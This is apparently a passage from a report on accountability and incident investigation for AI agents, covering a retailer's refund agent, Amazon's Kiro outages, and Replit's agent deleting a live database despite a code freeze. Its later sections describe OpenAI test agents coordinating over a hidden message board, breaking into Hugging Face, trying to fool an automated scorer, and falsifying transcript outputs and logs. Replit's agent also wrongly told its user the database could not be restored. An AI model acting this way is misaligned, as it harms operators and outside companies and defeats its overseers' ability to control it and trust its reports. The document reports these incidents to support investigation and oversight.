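The lawsuit is also the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs allege that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower. Taken alone, those figures show that at least 0.18 per cent of the denials were wrong and at least 0.02 per cent were right. UnitedHealth could have learned far more by having independent physicians review a random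 sample of denials.

No court has yet decided whether the algorithm replaced the physicians. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients argue that members overpaid for a human review they did not receive. UnitedHealth wanted to reply with the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop customers from challenging a price that a regulator has approved. On 1 September 2026, a magistrate judge allowed it to amend its answer and asked both sides to propose new dates (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but that may now be delayed.

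### Signs of a failing check

An organisation can look for warning signs well before a case reaches court. Near-zero overrides are suspicious if other evidence shows there are errors to find. If the retailer's clerks catch half of the 5 errors a day among the large refunds, they will overrule the agent about 12 or 13 times in a five-day week, and a week with no overrides would be almost impossible by chance. But if staff check a daily sample of 50 cases from an agent that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, most samples will contain no errors, so a day without overrides is not suspicious.

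Review times are harder to explain away. A clerk who must open a photograph, an order and a returns policy cannot do so in 5 seconds. In a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, patients allege that its PxDx system let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, which would have been too fast for anyone to read each claim. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the patients asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members.

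Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviews that take no longer when cases are more complicated. A reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise has probably stopped reviewing. Missed planted errors are the most direct evidence of this, and the organisation can respond by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or more training.

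These measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and they lose their value if they become targets. A clerk whose bonus depends on her override rate will override decisions that were correct, and one whose reviews must last 4 minutes will leave the window open while she does something else. Shah should also look for any target that rewards agreement with the agent, such as refunds cleared per hour, and remove it before she questions the clerks about their override rates.

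## Checking what people say against what is written

The refund agent's register, approval rules and logs help only if they match how people at the retailer really decide. Suppose that before the January sales the finance director phones Priya Shah and agrees to raise the limit for requests the agent may settle without a clerk from 100 to 150 pounds. The director wants the limit back at 100 when the sales end, and somebody to keep an eye on electrical goods until then. Shah tells the engineer, who changes the limit that afternoon. In March the limit is still 150 pounds, the approval rules still list it as 100, and nobody has paid special attention to electrical goods.

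Spoken accountability is who people say is responsible in meetings, calls and verbal approvals, while written accountability is who is responsible according to policies, role charts, sign-offs, system permissions and logs. The finance director accepted the higher limit by telephone on two conditions, but there is no written record of her acceptance, and the change history shows only the engineer's name.

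### How the two come apart

An unlogged verbal approval is probably the easiest gap in the record to create, because it takes no effort and everyone involved knows what they agreed. It becomes a problem when one of them leaves or something goes wrong. An engineer who got approval on a call to raise a limit then looks as though he raised it on his own, and he has to rely on two people senior to him to remember the call the way he does.

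Other gaps arise because the document is inaccurate. A responsibility chart may list Shah as accountable for the refund rules when her colleagues all know that she has never been able to refuse the operations director.

Written records can also contradict each other. A policy may let only trained clerks approve large refunds, while the payment system still accepts approvals from a clerk who moved to marketing months ago. Auditors use the policy to decide whom to question, so this mismatch lets someone approve a refund without having to explain it.

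Someone may also edit a document after others have read it, so the version they remember no longer matches the file. The change is often an honest correction, but a reader cannot tell without a history of edits.

### What each form does well

Speech conveys context and doubt. When the finance director said yes on the telephone, Shah could hear that she was uneasy about electrical goods and could ask why. An approval form would have shown only a ticked box. People also make commitments to each other through speech. If a team leader tells a clerk "I'll watch it tonight", the clerk can go home, and both know whom to ask in the morning.

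A written record is still available after staff leave. A new finance director can read a dated note to see what her predecessor accepted, but she cannot consult the predecessor's telephone calls. Other people can also check the note against the payment system, which they cannot do with a memory. Written records matter most after a bad result, when those involved may sincerely remember being more cautious than they were.

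The best evidence depends on what is being checked. The telephone call is better evidence of what the finance director agreed to than the approval rules are, but the payment system is the best evidence of what the agent can do now.

### Why an agent gets only the written version

Employees cope with these gaps by using what they know about each other. A clerk who finds that the chart is out of date asks around until she finds the right person, whereas the agent works from its configuration. Shariff (2026) builds a theory around this difference in *The Authority Resolution Framework*. He describes five "domains" in which a company represents itself, and argues that the right to decide has to match across all of them before anyone can safely delegate it to software.

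Shariff's example is a consumer goods company with rules about discounts. A country manager may approve up to 10 per cent off the list price, a regional director must approve anything larger, and the finance department must also agree to anything above 25 per cent. The rules are clear, but each domain can drift from them.

| Domain | What it covers | How it drifts in the pricing example |
|---|---|---|
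| Social | Formal roles and informal influence | Sales teams still take discounts to the previous director, who now has another job |
| Business | The meaning of shared terms | Sales measures a discount against list price, finance against the net invoice price |
| Process | Documented procedures | Managers approve urgent deals aloud or by email and log them later |
| Machine | Code and permissions | The pricing system still recognises the previous director and blocks the new one |
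| Real world | What the decision changes | The approver cannot yet see what the discount will do to the profit margin |

The disagreement about terms can change who decides. If a product has a list price of 100 pounds and a net price of 90, a reduction of 9.50 pounds is 9.5 per cent of the list price but 10.6 per cent of the net price, so only finance would send it to the regional director.

If the company configured an agent from the pricing system's permissions, the agent would follow an out-of-date list of directors and have no record of the person sales teams actually consult. In Shariff's account, an agent uses whichever version its makers gave it and cannot detect on its own that the other versions differ. Shariff constructed the case to explain the theory rather than taking it from a single real company, though each element is familiar.

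The framework writes an authority relation as

AR = (Actor, Action, Object, Domain-Context, Justification-Chain, DNA-Coefficient).

For the regional director, the actor is her role, the action is to approve, the object is a discount above 10 per cent, the context is the group of countries she covers, and the justification is the dated pricing policy. The sixth term measures how far practice departs from these five. It is zero when they match exactly, and otherwise its direction shows whether her real authority is above or below that of the documented role.

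Shariff proposes three ways to estimate the gap between written and actual authority. The first compares the approver in the log with the person who actually made the decision, reconstructed from emails and notes. The second maps who meets and writes to whom, which raises privacy problems. The third asks staff whom they would consult on a borderline case. A separate check covers whoever sets the AI agent's objective, its permitted actions and the data it consults about its own authority, since this person may hold more power than the organisation chart shows. Before anyone uses a score, the business side must confirm that the policy is current, an engineer must confirm that the evidence is complete, and a compliance or audit officer must confirm that the intended use is proportionate.

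Nobody has tested any of this yet, and Shariff gives no weights for combining the estimates into one number. The comparison of approvers is useful without the rest, but it depends on how people log verbal approvals. Shariff points out that if they log them afterwards, the entry needs the time of the decision as well as the time of typing.

Shariff's claim that an agent cannot perceive informal authority at all, because nobody has written it down, seems too strong. An agent that can read a company's email and chat would find plenty of traces of it. But someone with the authority to decide would still have to say whether the agent should act on them, because the company may want to end the previous director's influence.

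A healthcare programme shared by several agencies ran into a related problem when it added a language model to analyse its data. Its information systems held few records of people's roles, intentions or commitments. An interpretive study of three episodes in the programme found that the model's explanations broke down wherever data about commitments were missing. The equivalent at the retailer would be a clerk handing a difficult refund to the team leader across the desk without recording it. The log would show only that the case had stopped moving, and any reason a model gave for the delay would be a guess.

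The study's remedy is to record what people said to one another and what they committed to do as a result, as well as functional data. It recommends tagging records with roles and intentions, logging conversations and having people and AI review cases together. These ideas come from one programme and still need a field trial. Logging conversations could also do harm, because people who know they are being recorded may stop voicing doubts.

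### What record-keeping does to the work

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when organisations try to log everything, the obvious remedy for an unlogged telephone call. The researchers recruited 400 people with software experience through the research platform Prolific and surveyed the first 100 who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

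| What practitioners reported | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The organisation automatically records information about its system | 87 |
| It still keeps some records by hand | 47 |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58 |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22 |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23 |
| The organisation must record things it would rather not | 16 |
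| It has found problems in its records, such as missing details | 16 |

Of the 58 who saw changes in the organisation, 50 called them positive. Some said colleagues took more care over customer details or became more serious about documenting what mattered. Others said colleagues felt watched and lost focus. One respondent had seen people alter information in bulk to meet their performance targets and change it back after the audit.

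These are practitioners' own reports, partly about their colleagues, so the 23 is a rough guide to how common evasion is. The true figure could be higher, because people who falsify records have good reason to hide it.

Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for the way organisations rearrange work to produce records, and for the effects that follow. They adapt the idea from Philip Agre, who in 1993 described how companies reorganise an activity so that computers can track it. The company breaks the work into units a computer can record and makes staff work in those units, and the staff adjust to the recording. For example, when employers began counting the days on which employees tapped their cards at the door, some tapped in, had a coffee and went home. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. The card records became more elaborate, but they still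 measured presence at the door rather than work.

The same thing could happen with the refund agent. If the payment system requires a clerk to enter a reason for every approval above 100 pounds, she will soon find a phrase that always works, such as "reviewed in line with policy". The record is then complete and will protect her in a dispute, but Shah learns nothing from it. The main objection to adding more records is that people write them to defend themselves, and writing them takes time from the work they describe. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, raises a similar concern and urges regulators to put substantive accountability before procedural compliance. Only two of those studies ran controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews, so there is little firm evidence about which kinds of record improve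 decisions.

The best reply is to distinguish a log that someone compiles after a decision from a short record that people write before it. The author of an early record does not yet know the outcome and cannot shape the reasons to fit it. Colleagues can also still change the decision when they read it. For the January limit, a few lines would have been enough:

> 18 December 2026: The limit for refunds without a clerk rises from 100 to 150 pounds until 31 January. The finance director agrees, provided the team leader reads every electrical refund in that range. The team leader objects that she has no time on Saturdays. Shah goes ahead and adds a clerk on Saturdays. The engineer will restore the old limit on 1 February.

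Automatic logging would have captured the new limit and the engineer's name, but not the condition, the objection or the end date, so someone has to write those down. The objection is the most valuable of these because, if wrong refunds for electrical goods rise every Saturday, Shah will know where to look and the record will show that the team leader had warned of the problem.

People may use a note like this defensively too, recording objections to protect themselves or staying silent because the director will read it. Requiring the note only for the few decisions that change a limit, a permission or an owner should help, because people who fill in a form like this 50 times a day stop thinking about what they write. Chappidi and colleagues did not compare records by when people wrote them, so the case for early records rests on argument.

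### Amazon, Kiro and a disputed approval rule

Accounts of two episodes at Amazon differ widely, even though the engineers involved had excellent logs. The public does not have those logs, so much of what follows relies on unnamed employees, leaked documents and Amazon's own statements.

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, went down for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the outage began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon wrote an internal postmortem of the outage. Several employees said it was the second time in recent months that one of the company's AI tools had been at the centre of a disruption.

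Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, not AI. It said a misconfigured role had given broader access than it should have, which could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Amazon, the event affected one service, which customers use to analyse their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. The company confirmed that it had since introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

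GeekWire observed that many outlets had treated the story as a test of who, or what, is responsible when such a tool goes wrong. Amazon and the employees disagree less about the events than they might appear to. Amazon's statement does not contradict the report that Kiro deleted the environment, and the employees did not claim that the agent had broken through its access controls. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention and, The Stack reports, called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

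Amazon also told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which means somebody believed the role was narrower than its written permissions. Calling the result "user error" does not identify who granted those permissions or who should have checked them, and an organisation would need both names to prevent a repeat. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the review rule covers an agent's production access.

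In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon attributed the failure to a code deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that it was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week.

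Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of technology for Amazon's shop, asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note for the meeting, which referred to a "trend of incidents" with a wide impact and included "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note listed as a contributing cause new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". According to the newspaper's account of the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

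Other outlets repeated the rule as settled. Ars Technica, for example, ran its copy of the report under the headline *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon told Fortune that no such requirement existed, and said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

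Someone also removed the document's reference to generative AI before the meeting, according to Roytburg, who writes that the Financial Times had seen both versions. Six days later, Fortune (2026) credited the report of the deletion to CNBC instead. Neither article establishes who removed the words or why. An executive may have wanted to hide an embarrassing pattern, or an engineer may have found that the evidence did not support one. A tracked edit with a one-line explanation would have let Amazon's staff know which it was.

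| Point in dispute | Employees or internal documents, as reported | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December interruption | Engineers let Kiro work without intervention | A misconfigured role |
| A second AWS incident involving AI | It happened within a few months of the other | No second event affected AWS |
| AI's part in the shop's outages | One factor in a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025 | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
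| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | Junior and mid-level engineers need it | They do not need it |
| Other controls | "Controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop | Peer review for access to live AWS systems; updated internal guidance |

Some of these conflicts may be differences in wording. Amazon said in February that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false, but in March the Financial Times quoted the company as saying that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true of an incident that only employees noticed.

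An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then makes the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. Amazon describes something similar in the one incident it accepts, where an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In the same statement, Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let a user error spread too widely. That is consistent only if the cause was the engineer's decision to follow the advice and not the advice itself. The more practical finding is that nobody had updated the wiki, and the tool had no way to detect that people no longer worked as the wiki described. Some engineers gave the Financial Times a different explanation, that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day, but Amazon disputes this too.

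The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. Treadwell may have proposed it and then dropped it, or one group of teams may have adopted it while the company did not. Peer review for live AWS systems is a different control that concerns access, not seniority or the use of AI, so confirming it is not an admission that the reported rule exists. Outsiders can't settle the matter from press reports, but an Amazon engineer could probably check for her own team in a few minutes by submitting a harmless AI-assisted change and seeing whether the system accepts it without a senior colleague's approval.

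### Asking five people separately

Any organisation can run a similar test on itself before an incident. It takes about 75 minutes of conversation and an hour or two of reading the records.

1. Choose one specific action, such as paying a 600-pound refund for a washing machine. "Refunds" is too vague to produce useful answers.
2. Pick five people who see the action from different positions: the owner, someone who does the work, a supervisor, the engineer who configures the system and someone whose budget is at risk.
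3. Ask each of them alone who can approve the action, who can stop it and who can reverse it. Then ask who did so the last time.
4. Write the answers down before opening any document.
5. Compare them with the chart or rules, the live permissions and the log.
6. For each mismatch, have someone with the authority to do so decide which version is right, change the others and test the result.

The conversations need to be separate because people in a group tend to agree with the most senior person. Asking about the last time matters because people tend to answer "who can approve this?" by reciting the policy. Five people are not a statistical sample, and a small team may need only three. An internal auditor or a manager from another department should ask the questions, since clerks may hesitate to tell Shah that they don't follow her rules.

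At the retailer, an auditor gets these answers about the washing machine.

| Person | Who can approve it? | Who can stop the agent? | Who can get the money back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | A clerk on large refunds | Me, Tom Reid or the team leader on duty | The team leader |
| Clerk | I can, but above 500 pounds I ask the team leader | The team leader | Nobody |
| Weekend team leader | The clerk, once I've agreed | I can | Finance |
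| Engineer | Any account in the refunds group | Any account with the payments switch | Finance |
| Finance director | A clerk | Shah | My payments manager |

She then opens the records. The approval rules let a clerk decide any request above 100 pounds and do not mention the team leader. One of the nine accounts in the refunds group belongs to the clerk who moved to marketing. The payments switch works for Shah, Tom Reid and the three weekday team leaders, but not for the two who work at weekends. The team leader may reverse refunds between 50 and 100 pounds, but the rules give nobody the power to reverse larger ones.

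The log lists 40 refunds above 500 pounds last month, each with only a clerk's name. The auditor reads the clerks' messages, asks them about the refunds the messages don't explain, and finds that a team leader made the decision in 26 of the 40. By Shariff's measure, the approver in the log differs from the real one in 65 per cent of cases, and in those cases the real approver is more senior. If the retailer later configured an automated approver from this log, it would copy the clerks' part in the decisions and leave out the team leader's.

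| Mismatch | Which version is wrong | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Team leaders decide refunds above 500 pounds, but neither the rules nor the log show it | The rules and the log | The payment system asks for the team leader's approval as well, with a line for her reason |
| Weekend team leaders cannot stop the agent | The permissions | The IT team adds both accounts, and each team leader makes a test stop on her next shift |
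| A former clerk can approve refunds | The permissions | The IT team removes the account and checks the group whenever someone changes jobs |
| Nobody agrees who can recover a large payment | The rules, which leave it out | Shah and the finance director give the task to the payments manager |

The missing weekend permission is the most urgent problem. Shah, the clerk and the weekend team leader all gave answers that matched the register, but all three were wrong about weekends. Five people may agree only because they have all read the same document, so the permissions need checking even when the answers match. The faulty update in the earlier example cost 1,000 pounds an hour. At that rate, two hours spent trying to reach Shah on a Saturday would cost the retailer 2,000 pounds.

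Until somebody settles a mismatch between the rules and the permissions, the retailer should let only people who appear in both approve the release of money. In the meantime, anyone listed in either should be able to stop the agent, because a needless halt only delays some refunds.

The rules never required team leaders to review large refunds, but Shah lets them continue because each review costs only about 1 pound. If 5 per cent of 600-pound refunds are wrong and the clerk misses half of the mistakes, a team leader who catches only one in ten of the missed ones still saves an average of 1.50 pounds per refund. The auditor will repeat the five conversations whenever one of the five people changes jobs or the engineer changes the agent's permissions, and in any case before Shah and the finance director decide in March whether to renew the agent.

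## Investigating incidents that moved faster than human review

The auditor uses the five conversations to test the retailer's arrangements before anything goes wrong. After an incident, the company needs a postmortem, a written review of what happened, why, and what will change. Software teams developed the method for outages in which people took most of the important steps and could describe them the next day. An AI agent can finish its work before anyone checks it, and its account of that work may be wrong.

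### The ordinary postmortem

A postmortem usually has four parts. The timeline lists what happened and when, including when people noticed. The impact section counts the harm, such as customers affected and money lost. The section on contributing causes explains why the system allowed the failure, and covers more than one cause because a serious failure usually needs several things to go wrong together. The last part lists actions, each with an owner and a date.

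Many software companies write blameless postmortems, which describe people's mistakes without treating them as misconduct. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, made an early and influential case for this practice in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), drawing on the work of accident researcher Sidney Dekker. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) spread the practice further and traced it to aviation and healthcare, where mistakes can be fatal.

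An engineer who deleted the wrong table knows better than anyone why the command looked right to her. If she expects punishment, she will leave that out, and her managers will conclude that she was careless. The next engineer who sees the same confusing screen will then make the same mistake. Allspaw thought engineers were still accountable under this approach, because in return for safety from punishment they had to give a full account and help prevent a repeat.

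### When nobody approved the step

Investigators can normally identify who approved a step, but when an agent settles a request every 43 seconds, often no one did. They then have to turn to the people who made the step possible: those who gave the agent its permissions, set its limits, chose what to monitor and received the alarms.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to the agent's account, which Lemkin published, it had run a command that updates a database's structure to match the code after some queries came back empty.

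Each of those steps is plausible. An empty result can mean that the structure is out of date, and developers routinely run such commands on test databases. But together the steps destroyed data that nobody had agreed to lose. A reviewer might well have approved the command unless the request also showed that the database was live and a freeze was in force.

Nobody approved the deletion, so the useful findings are about how the agent was set up. It could change the live database while it was developing the application, and the freeze existed only as an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development and live databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

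The Replit incident is an imperfect example of harm from accumulated steps, because the freeze prohibited the last step regardless of the earlier ones. A much larger incident a year later shows the pattern more clearly.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports published on 26 August give the fullest accounts. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describes what they found when OpenAI let them examine its records.

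OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

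The discussions began during a training run on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in a software store that many agents shared. Other agents found notes there and added their own. They used credentials that OpenAI had given them and, at this stage, exploited no flaw. Leaving or reading a note in a shared store is harmless. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board of this kind during the July tests, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

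The timeline of such an incident needs two columns, one for what the machines did and one for what the people did, with all times from the same clock. These dates come mainly from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote the first known file to the shared store | No recorded response |
| 12 May | Posted the first message | No recorded response |
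| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the intrusion and rebuilt the store |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | OpenAI had let the tests resume on 7 July |
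| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | No key events listed | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's systems | An alert came at 12:03; staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | No key events listed | OpenAI linked the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then the public |

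At its fastest, the attack moved too quickly for any ordinary review. Agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after the first confidential data left Hugging Face. On 19 July, while OpenAI's staff were looking into the alert, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys.

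But speed explains only part of the failure. Two weeks passed between the advice of 27 June and the break-in, enough time for a person to act. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Somebody in the company had seen the board in May, and the responders of 27 June had linked it to the test.

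Under OpenAI's most promising remedy, a severe alert now pages staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, whereas under the new rule it would have stopped unless somebody could show that the alert was mistaken. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but this is weaker evidence because the company improved the monitoring after learning what to look for.

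### Who investigated, and with what access

OpenAI investigated its own systems with help from the security company CrowdStrike. Hugging Face separately reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, five days before OpenAI took responsibility. Each company held part of the evidence, and they connected their inquiries on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

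The independent investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in depth with nine researchers. They began with about 80 selected transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what agents did. They later had about 285, but these turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 more, chosen by a simple search, with some overlap.

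To check that set of about 1,300 agents, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. They traced 93 to an exact action and another six to a likely agent. They failed to trace only one, so the agents in the set probably wrote at least 95 per cent of the messages. The extra access mattered because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which a report published after the planned two days would have left out.

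The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later, so only OpenAI's account covers the decision of 27 June, perhaps the most important human decision in the case. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it.

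The Decoder reports that METR wants a fuller inquiry into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. This could take weeks or months.

The two reports give different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions would do little to stop agents trying to fool the scorer. The second account seems to explain what happened in July better because it is based on a close reading of messages and transcripts, but neither set of investigators could question the main model.

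A smaller difference is over when the new board began on 8 July. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01, while Wijk and colleagues place the first message at about 23:00. OpenAI may be counting a test entry that an agent made seven hours before it posted anything for others to read. Investigators should therefore define each event in a timeline as well as date it.

Investigators do not know why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Published accounts changed as more evidence came in. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a failure if each correction has a date, because readers can then see what the organisation knew at the time. Amazon edited its briefing note without explanation, which made this harder for readers to see.

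### An agent's explanation is a claim

After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, the postmortem would have recorded a permanent loss.

Investigators can use both the reasoning text an agent generates as it works and the explanation it gives when someone asks about the incident later. The reasoning text is usually more valuable because it precedes the outcome. At OpenAI, agents were remarkably frank in this text about cheating and faking evidence for the scorer.

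An agent's reasoning can be frank but factually wrong. These agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any that had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was using no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out. Their reasoning helps explain what they did next but is not evidence of how the test worked.

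Interpretations of an agent's motives need similar care. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's postmortem, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. The events he reconstructed may support that, but an intruder surveying a building before a burglary would show the same pattern, so an investigator should record the actions as facts and the motive as an inference.

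For the refund agent, the payment system's record comes first, then the reasoning the agent logged at the time, and last any explanation it generated afterwards. If the agent wrote that a customer sent no photograph, somebody should check whether the customer's message has an attachment.

### Logs, versions and reruns

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified what the record showed for some commands in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. In one test, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the forgeries they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

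Agents also edited log files inside their own workspaces. This didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. That supports the register's rule of keeping the record beyond the agent's reach. But the falsified commands show that a protected log can still accurately record a false output, so investigators need a second source, such as the payment system or the receiving company.

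OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both findings can be true if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report explains the difference. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

Speed also matters when collecting evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but cannot rule it out. A copy made during the response to the first alert would have shown whether any messages posted up to then were later changed.

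The investigators also need the agent as it was during the incident, including the model version, its instructions, the documents it read, its tools and permissions, and any messages from other agents. QCon San Francisco's *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, warns that all of these may have changed by the time an investigation ends. Containment can also hinder an investigation. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main research model, which was a sensible precaution but meant that nobody could rerun it. A sealed copy that investigators can use in an isolated environment would keep the model contained and still let them examine it.

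Reruns can mislead even when the company has kept everything, because many AI models give different answers to the same input. Suppose the refund agent makes a particular mistake in 1 run out of 20. The chance that the mistake does not appear in ten reruns is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. An investigator needs 59 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A failure to reproduce the mistake therefore means very little without the number of reruns.

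The conditions in which an agent is rerun may affect the result more than chance does. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack its surroundings could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. An investigator who reran an agent under those conditions could easily conclude that it had never been dangerous.

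### Reading 70,000 messages

At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages would take one person about 583 hours to read, or 73 eight-hour days. That estimate is optimistic because the total includes thousands of files, which take longer to read. The transcripts would take far longer still, since many run to millions of tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average). If a typical transcript had 2 million tokens, it would take around 100 hours to read, and all 1,300 would take around 130,000 hours.

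Investigators can read a random sample instead. Reading 500 messages takes about four hours, and if 60 per cent of them concern the attack, the true share is probably within 4 or 5 percentage points of that. But like the daily sample of refunds, a random sample easily misses rare messages. If a kind of message appears once in every 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 61 per cent chance of containing none.

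The alternative is to have AI read the whole record. Suppose 100 of the 70,000 messages matter, and the AI finds 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 90 important messages and 699 others, which a person can check in under seven hours. This spares people nearly all of the reading, but the AI misses ten important messages and nobody knows which. Reading 500 of the unflagged messages would give only about a 7 per cent chance of finding any of the ten. Investigators can test the AI better by adding some messages they already know to be important and counting how many it finds, much as Shah tests her clerks with planted errors.

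Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Their AI readers left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified commands, and a later search designed to find tampering still missed some. Such errors do not average out, because a reader that fails to recognise one kind of forgery may miss every example of it.

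The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were summarising. In one case an agent had put a misleading description on a malicious code change, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reading model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. They think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

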